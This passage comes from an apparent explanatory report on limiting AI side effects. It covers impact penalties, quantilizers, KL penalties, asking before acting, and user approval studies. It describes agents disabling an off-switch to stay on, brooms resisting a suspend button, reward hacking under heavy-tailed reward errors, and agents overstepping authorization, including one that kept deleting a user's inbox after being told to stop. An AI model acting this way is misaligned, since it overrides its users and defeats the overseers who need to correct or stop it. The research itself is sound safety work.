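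The last row shows how much the method can depend on prediction. In the off-switch grid, the agent has two steps to disable the switch before it shuts down. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives it 250 points of future reward. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step gives 249, so an agent that looks at a single step sees a difference of only 1. An agent that can predict being shut down if it keeps doing nothing sees a difference of almost 250.

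The penalty's weight, λ, also has to be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ended the episode and put every auxiliary goal out of reach, so the penalty for finishing, after scaling and weighting, was λ. The agent therefore received 1 − λ for finishing, or 0.33 at the usual setting, and it never finished when λ was above 1.

### A larger test in SafeLife

These grids had only dozens of states and one built-in side effect each. SafeLife, a test suite by Wainwright and Eckersley, has billions of states. It is based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so one disturbance can spread chaotically. The agent earns points for a task such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its reward doesn't depend on the green cells, but a hidden score compares their final arrangement with the one that would have resulted if the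 agent had left them alone.

Learning from random rewards for every possible view of such a large world would take far too long. Turner and colleagues instead let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress what it saw into one number. They used that number as the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent about a million steps learning to pursue it, then 3.9 million learning its actual task with the penalty. This version left out the scaling term.

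The researchers compared the method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, both without a penalty and with a penalty for plain distance from the starting state. For each task, they generated four sets of eight levels and trained agents with five random seeds on each set.

| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's | Agent penalised for plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
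| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The results support the method, though the benefit varied widely. Penalising plain distance from the starting state prevented side effects well in the first three tasks, because almost nothing there changed without the agent, so that distance was nearly the same as the hidden score. When new cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually achieved nothing. This is again the weakness of using the starting state as a baseline in a world that changes by itself.

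The agents in these tests were judged on the same levels they had trained on. In a separate experiment on the easiest task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but every version of the method still caused fewer than PPO, even when each episode used a new level. Raising the final weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain the results with four and eight auxiliary goals, which surprised them because adding goals had reduced side effects in the small grids. The method also doesn't prevent serious mistakes while the agent is learning.

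In their 2021 review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans called the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but concluded that important challenges remained.

### What if the task requires a large change?

Many useful jobs change the world permanently, so a rule against irreversible changes would forbid them. Building a factory disturbs the land, for example, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

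They answer that an impact measure penalises change but doesn't prohibit it. Breaking the vase saves only a little time, while breaking the eggs is the only way to get the omelette, so with a suitable β the penalty outweighs the benefit of breaking the vase but not the benefit of breaking the eggs. Suppose the omelette is worth 1 point and needs six eggs. Each broken egg halves the number of states still within reach, so breaking all six incurs a penalty of 63/64 of β. The robot will make the omelette if β is below about 1.02 and spare the vase if β is above about 0.31, so the designer has a wide range to choose from. Turner and colleagues suggest that she could start with a very high β, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful.

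This answer works for small errands but is less convincing if the robot cooks first and then carries the box. After it cooks six eggs, only 1/64 of the original states are still within reach. Breaking the vase removes half of those, so the penalty is now β/128, or about 0.008 when β is 1. That is far too small to stop the robot from breaking the vase, although the same β would easily have done so before it cooked. Dividing the loss by what is still attainable, as Turner and colleagues do with their scaling term, would restore the penalty in this example.

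Scaling doesn't correct for the size of the reward. If a building project is worth 1,000 points and the penalty for breaking a vase is 0.2, the robot will break the vase whenever doing so raises the project's value by more than 0.02%. The designer could raise the penalty's weight, but that would also increase the penalty for changes the project needs. The amount of harm the penalty allows therefore tends to grow with the value of the task.

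### Why language-model agents rarely use these measures

Few researchers seem to have applied impact measures to language-model agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), work on the effects of these agents' actions has mostly dealt with evaluation. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, for instance, relies on lists of permitted changes, which impact measures were meant to make unnecessary.

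One obstacle is the number of states, because exact relative reachability compares every pair of them. The room with 80 states has 6,400 pairs, but a mailbox with 100 messages, each kept, archived or deleted, has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ states. Attainable utility preservation avoids these comparisons, but the agent must first learn how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal. In SafeLife this took a million steps of practice, which would be unacceptable in a working mailbox.

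These methods also require the agent to observe the relevant state of the world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that this largely confines them to simple settings such as gridworlds, because advanced agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can fully observe. For example, if an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the important change is in what that person now knows, which is hard to observe. It is also hard to predict what would have happened otherwise, because that depends on what colleagues and customers would have done.

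Even deciding which digital actions are reversible is difficult. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of his ratings matched the original labels. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it. Anyone designing a numerical penalty for irreversibility would have to settle the same questions.

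*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) may be the closest adaptation. It keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that score actions. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a designated safe action. The penalty's weight, λ, is adjusted automatically. If the target is an average of 0.1 violations per step and the step size for updating λ is 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel one violation, and the long-run average settles at or below the target.

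Overman and Bayati tested this in text-based adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which people had labelled ethical violations such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions by how well they served the game's objectives, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The results below are for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

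| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% with no clear loss of reward, while the strictest removed most of the benefit of playing to win. In a separate coding test, weaker models kept a stronger model's deliberate misbehaviour close to the chosen rate, but the stronger model solved fewer problems.

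This is a useful way to limit a known kind of harm, but it isn't a general impact measure. Each overseer was told to watch for one concern, such as harm or honesty, so someone had already listed what mattered, if only in broad terms. The method also requires feedback after each step on whether a violation occurred. Overman and Bayati warn that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run average. For example, an agent that deletes one live database in 10,000 steps would easily meet a 5% target.

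Other recent penalties are narrower still, because someone has to specify in advance what to penalise. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do each other favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. Penalising that damage reduced the share of favours that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%, while agents granted 70.5% of requests, down from 77.5%. If both figures cover the same requests, harmful favours fell from 34% to 17% of requests and harmless ones rose from 43% to 54%. But the researchers had to decide beforehand whose losses to count. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with penalties for breaking specific written rules, such as a requirement to check a condition before acting, and violations of those rules fell almost to zero in its controlled tasks.

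Some programs that check an agent's actions before they take effect still use the idea of reachability. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks a change unless a hand-written table of tools shows a good enough way to reverse it. On simulated customer-service tasks, average task reward rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, it rose for four of six models, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but fell for the two strongest. Kang and colleagues caution that this reward doesn't measure how much harm the program prevented. The program also scores every irreversible action as zero, so it treats the loss of one file much like the loss of a thousand.

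Undoing an action can bring back the problem of the starting-state baseline. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and someone else then added legitimate work to it. Restoring the saved copy returned the file exactly to its starting state but erased that work, much as the robot in the restaurant took away the customer's lunch.

### Changing the surroundings instead

The computer scientist Sandhya Saisubramanian and her colleagues have proposed changing the robot's surroundings instead of its objective, an approach called environment shaping. A person who knows the place makes small changes that reduce the damage but still let the robot finish its task. In the room with the three routes, that person could put the vase on a shelf and run the cable under a protective cover. The robot could then take its four-step route without harming anything, and nobody would have to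 choose a baseline or a weight.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a related argument about language-model agents, which may have to undo some of their work when a user changes a request halfway through. According to the paper, better tools can make those steps easier to undo, but a better model, prompt or planner can't. Developers can make actions reversible by default, add ways to compensate for those that aren't, and postpone irreversible steps.

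Moving the vase protects only the vase, so a person who makes a room safe one object at a time can overlook things, just as the designer can when she lists penalties. Some changes to software are much more general. A system that keeps every deleted file for 30 days protects files that nobody thought to mention, although it can't take back a message that somebody has already read.

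## Does it help to optimise less hard, or to ask first

An impact measure changes the objective but leaves the search as thorough as before. Other proposals allow for a flawed objective and change how the system uses it. The system can search less hard for a high score, or check with a person before it acts.

### The broom that keeps fetching water

Asking a system for less does not always make it optimise less hard. The enchanted broom in Wiener's essay had only a modest job, and it nearly drowned the apprentice. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses Disney's version of the story to explain why. Mickey Mouse writes a program that makes a broom fill a cauldron. The broom's score depends only on whether the cauldron is full, so extra water earns no extra points.

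The broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. A program that maximises its expected score will therefore keep trying to make success more likely, even when it is already 99.9% sure. Suppose a full cauldron scores 1 point and each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt. The first extra bucket adds 0.0005 points to the expected score, and the tenth adds about 0.000001. Nothing in the objective offsets even the smaller gain, so the broom keeps fetching water.

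A small penalty for effort would stop the broom. If each bucket carried a penalty of 0.0001 points, the broom would fetch three more and stop, because the fourth would add only 0.00006. But this penalty doesn't depend on damage. Suppose the broom could, in a single action, open a sluice that would flood the workshop and reduce the doubt from 0.1% to 0.01%. It would do so, because it would gain 0.0009 points and lose only 0.0001 to the penalty.

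A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a set standard, rather than looking for the best one. In the room with the vase, suppose the robot accepts any route that scores at least 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.9. All three routes pass, and the standard gives the robot no reason to prefer the clean one. If it picks at random, it damages something two times in three. With a standard of 0.6, only the route through the vase passes. Satisficing doesn't rule out harmful plans, because the standard is based on the same flawed score that an optimiser would maximise.

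### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful way to limit optimisation, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan in ordinary behaviour, such as how likely a person would be to choose it. It ranks the plans by expected score and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by base probability.

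Suppose that one in 1,000 of the plans a person might choose is disastrous, and that a flawed objective gives it the highest score.

| Method | Chance of the disastrous plan | Average rank of the chosen plan (100 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose as a person would | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1% | 95 |
| 1% quantilizer | 10% | 99.5 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100 |

The 10% quantilizer gains 45 places over ordinary behaviour and adds 0.9 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Tightening it to 1% gains only another 4.5 places and adds another nine percentage points to the risk.

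The table shows the worst case, because no objective, however bad, can make a plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm, which is the sum of each plan's harm multiplied by its probability, therefore can't exceed 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. This limit is 10 times for a 10% quantilizer and 100 times for a 1% quantilizer. Unlike the designer who penalised damage to the vase, someone using a quantilizer doesn't need to know what the harm is.

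According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score of any method that caps how much it can raise any plan's probability. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simple approximation, drawing N plans from the base distribution and taking the best. With ten draws, the chance of including the disastrous plan is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, the same as for the 10% quantilizer.

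MIRI's examples show how the base distribution can help. A system told to cure cancer might lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. Hardly anyone would try this, so its base probability is tiny and a quantilizer will rarely choose it. A satisficer could also build a maximiser to do its work, since a maximiser is very likely to reach the required standard. If people rarely build maximisers, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

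*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the idea to agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, then picks at random one whose observed reward reaches a set level and stays there. In one example, a shower is the only place that gives a robot an inflated reward. If 100 states reach the required level, the robot ends up in the shower 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser would go straight there. The paper proves that the average loss of true reward is close to zero if corrupt states are a small share of the total and the agent can stay wherever it chooses. However, the agent must first visit every state, which in the office example would include breaking the vase.

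### What a quantilizer can't do

A quantilizer needs a safe base distribution. Cross and colleagues think their results favour designs such as quantilizers. In their railway example, when the crash has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, a 10% quantilizer crashes the trains 1% of the time and achieves an average human value of 0.89, up from 0.67 with no optimisation. But if the four settings start out equally likely, the crash fills the top tenth of the distribution, so the same quantilizer crashes the trains every time.

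Records of what people do may be a reasonable base for office work, because most office workers do little serious damage. They are less helpful for a job that no one has done before. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly where normal actions tend to turn out very well or very badly.

Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. A quantilizer with a 1% chance of disaster each day has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 days. Using a quantilizer to choose each small step can be much riskier than using it to choose a whole plan. Suppose leaking a company's customer records takes five steps, and a person would take each step one time in ten and complete all five once in 100,000 attempts. A 10% quantilizer that chooses between whole plans leaks the records at most once in 10,000 attempts. If it chooses each step separately and the harmful step always scores highest, it leaks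 them every time.

The bound also excludes good ideas that people rarely have. AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that a human would have had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing. A 10% quantilizer based on human play would choose it at most once in 1,000 games that reached the same position. The quantilizer would find such moves reliably only if q were about 0.01%, and the limit on harm would then be 10,000 times that of ordinary play. A quantilizer is therefore more useful for doing familiar work unusually well than for making discoveries.

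It is fairly easy to draw ten plans from an existing model and keep the best, but training a single model to behave as a quantilizer may be harder. One commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called it an open problem.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models already use a related restraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they start with a model that has learned to predict text and train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Then they train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. The quantity they maximise is:

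E[U(π)] − β × D_KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original or reference model, E[U(π)] is the average reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum covers every possible answer x. P(x) is the probability that the trained model gives that answer, and Q(x) is the probability that the reference model gives it.

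A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single plan can become, whereas the KL penalty limits only an average across plans. A 10% quantilizer makes each surviving plan ten times as likely, so its divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. Suppose a model learns to give one strange answer 1% of the time, when the reference model would have given it once in a million. The divergence is only about 0.08, even though the answer has become 10,000 times as likely. If the reward model wrongly gives that answer an enormous reward, the KL penalty will hardly discourage it.

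Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this matters. They treat the reward as true usefulness plus an error and ask how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed if it falls at least as fast as some exponential. Extreme values are still rare under heavy tails, but less so than under light tails.

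Suppose a fraction 10/t of a model's answers each receive a reward of about t, almost all of it error. These answers raise the model's average reward by about 10 points, whatever the value of t.

| Reward t of the faulty answers | How often the model gives them | Divergence if the reference chance is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if it is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
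| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the model can get the same 10 points with a divergence that shrinks towards zero, so even a very large β would not prevent it. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed and true usefulness is not, some models earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the reference model and being no more useful. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed. If the errors are also unrelated to usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the best-scoring model arbitrarily useful.

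The same division applies to a satisficer that picks at random from all the answers above a reward threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, then as the threshold rises, the average usefulness of the accepted answers eventually returns to what it was without selection, because nearly all the huge rewards come from huge errors.

To see which case real systems resemble, the researchers examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each and had Starling score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though the evidence for Starling on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that Starling overrated. A model that produced the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03 points, a very small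 gain for a divergence of about 13.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and future reward models may have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues also note that errors are probably not independent of usefulness, in which case light tails alone are not enough. For example, if a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones, the highest rewards will go to mediocre answers that it overrates.

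The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad models with a high reward exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training under a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to keep the divergence near a target. Once the reward is large, a model trained this way can gain more from making its rare faulty answers more extreme, while its other answers get worse, than from improving. Capping the reward would prevent this, but a cap can distort the goal. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

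### When is it worth asking?

A quantilizer and a KL penalty both limit what a system does with a flawed objective. If the system treats its objective as uncertain, it also has a reason to find out more about it. In a 2018 paper cited by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Eckersley argued against rigid objectives and for always keeping some uncertainty in them.

We can use the room with the vase to work out when asking first helps. Suppose the cable route is closed, and the robot doesn't know whether its owner minds about the vase. If she does, breaking it subtracts 1 point, or 0.81 after two steps of discounting. Asking her takes one step, and the robot then follows whichever route is better.

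| Chance that she minds | Score through the vase | Score on the clean route | Score if it asks first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.616 | 0.531 | 0.585 | Go through the vase |
| 25% | 0.454 | 0.531 | 0.562 | Ask |
| 60% | 0.170 | 0.531 | 0.523 | Take the clean route |

The robot asks only when it puts the chance between about 9% and 53%. Outside that range it is confident enough to act without asking, so its uncertainty gives no protection if that confidence is misplaced. It also asks only about possibilities that its objective includes. If it has never considered that someone might value the seedlings in the side room, it won't ask about them.

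The value of asking depends heavily on how long the answer takes. If the owner takes two steps to answer, asking is never better than taking the clean route, which is only two steps longer than the route through the vase. A robot under time pressure may therefore guess instead of asking, even if its objective gives full weight to her wishes.

### Changing the objective along the way

People can also correct a system without waiting for it to ask. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy drives the omitted attributes to their lowest values. They extended their model to let a person step in at regular intervals, look at the state of the world, and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

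If she can assume nothing about how the robot will raise its score, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, because it might destroy a huge amount of something she values for a tiny gain in the proxy. The researchers therefore assume again that the robot wastes nothing. Under that assumption, every stretch of optimisation is certain to help if she rebuilds the proxy at each check from the attributes that matter most at that moment, and if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks.

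Suppose the recommender that began at (1, 1, 7, 7) raises revenue by one unit a week. If its designers checked it after four weeks, they would find true utility at its peak of 20. If they waited six weeks, true utility would be back at its starting value of 16. The longest safe interval between checks shrinks as the machine gets faster, which makes Wiener's worry about fast machines precise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their best result by combining proxy updates with a ban on changing attributes the proxy omits. At each check, the proxy includes the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resource, and the robot holds everything else constant. Suppose revenue, quality, diversity and well-being start at 1, 3, 7 and 6.4, for a true utility of 17.4. The designers first have the robot trade diversity for revenue, which brings both to 5 and true utility to 19.4. The robot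 then trades well-being for quality, which brings both of those to 5 as well. True utility is now 20, the highest value possible, although no proxy covered more than two attributes.

This is a strong answer to the worry that every incomplete objective ends badly, but it requires a lot from the designers. They left well-being out of the proxy because it was extremely hard to measure, and now they have to know how much a small increase in it is worth. They also need a robot that will hold an attribute constant on request, which was the unsolved problem behind impact measures.

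The robot must also let them change its objective, which Soares explains is hard to arrange. If Mickey gives the broom a second goal that applies when somebody presses a suspend button, the broom has a reason to influence whether anyone presses the button. He could adjust the scores so that the broom expects the same score whether or not somebody presses it. But a broom with those scores behaves as though nobody will press the button, so it would approve an update that deletes the button's code. By 2017, Soares and his colleagues had found no design that kept the button working and gave the system no reason to control it.

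### Do agents that ask overstep less?

In AuthorizationBench, agents could ask a simulated user questions while they worked. Zhang and colleagues found that agents asked before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked and in 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't.

This correlation doesn't show that asking prevented any oversteps. Some tasks may make the limits more obvious, which would lead agents both to ask and to stay within them. The researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, and the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs where the agent asked a question. But they didn't adjust for the individual task. Researchers could test whether asking reduces oversteps by requiring agents to ask in a randomly chosen half of the runs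 and comparing how often they overstep in each half.

Even if asking caused the whole difference, agents that always asked would still overstep in about one run in seven. An agent can ask about the wrong thing, or ask permission for one step and then take another without permission. The simulated user was also more consistent than real users, since it answered whenever an agent contacted it and refused any proposal to go beyond the instruction.

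### What people do when an agent asks

In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the day's tasks required, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

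One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

| | Person decides every action | Model reviews first | Person's own rules |
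|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

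The rules did little because participants mostly left decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When the assistant asked, they usually agreed. They had approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group. The reviewing model had correctly sent all seven oversteps to the participants in its group, who approved nearly half of them. In each of the three groups, people had approved most or all of the oversteps that took place.

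Whether this counts as a failure depends on how we define overreach. Someone who agrees to a lounge pass when asked has arguably authorised it, even if the original task didn't call for one. Yan separates what the task required from what the person wanted, and measures overreach only against what the task required. But outcomes under the rules matched the preferences participants had stated beforehand no more closely than outcomes with the model reviewer did.

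The comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake. The three designs differed in several ways at once, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the group that wrote rules, though the results were similar without them. The approval rates in the last row of the table aren't fully comparable, because people who wrote rules saw only the actions they had marked "ask". We can conclude that giving people control over the rules doesn't ensure that they use it to set limits. Participants in all three groups said they felt well in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much a system blocks.

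### The cost of asking

Participants who decided every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that rate, an agent that took 100 actions a day would need 13 minutes of its user's attention, which might be more than the work is worth. Waiting for an answer can waste more time than giving one. An agent that stops to ask a question at midnight may do nothing until morning, and a user who loses a night's work this way may tell it not to ask again.

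Frequent prompts may also lead people to approve requests without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Yan cites this as a risk but didn't measure it, and a session with about two minutes of decisions is too short to reveal it. The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of oversteps.

If users do tire of approval requests over weeks, asking less often could lead them to block more oversteps. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, four of which are oversteps, and a fresh user refuses 60% of the oversteps they are asked about but a tired user refuses only 20%. If the agent asks about every action, the user tires and stops 0.8 oversteps on average. If it asks about only ten actions, including three of the oversteps, the user stays fresh and stops 1.8 on average.

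That gain depends on choosing the right ten actions, and an agent that doesn't recognise when it is overstepping won't ask. Users can't rely on telling it to ask, either. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

Separate software can hold an action until the user agrees, but it has to recognise which actions need approval. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools by their likely consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

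An agent can ask first without becoming much less useful. In tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands, the coding product that asked before continuing, finished about as many tasks as its more permissive rivals. Asking probably reduces usefulness more in long jobs where nobody is there to answer.

Yan suggests narrower rules and fewer hard stops. After a user has approved several messages to the same colleague, the system could offer to allow all messages to that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. The experiment did not include either idea. A countdown makes sense for moving an email to another folder, but it would not protect a live database from deletion while its owner was asleep.
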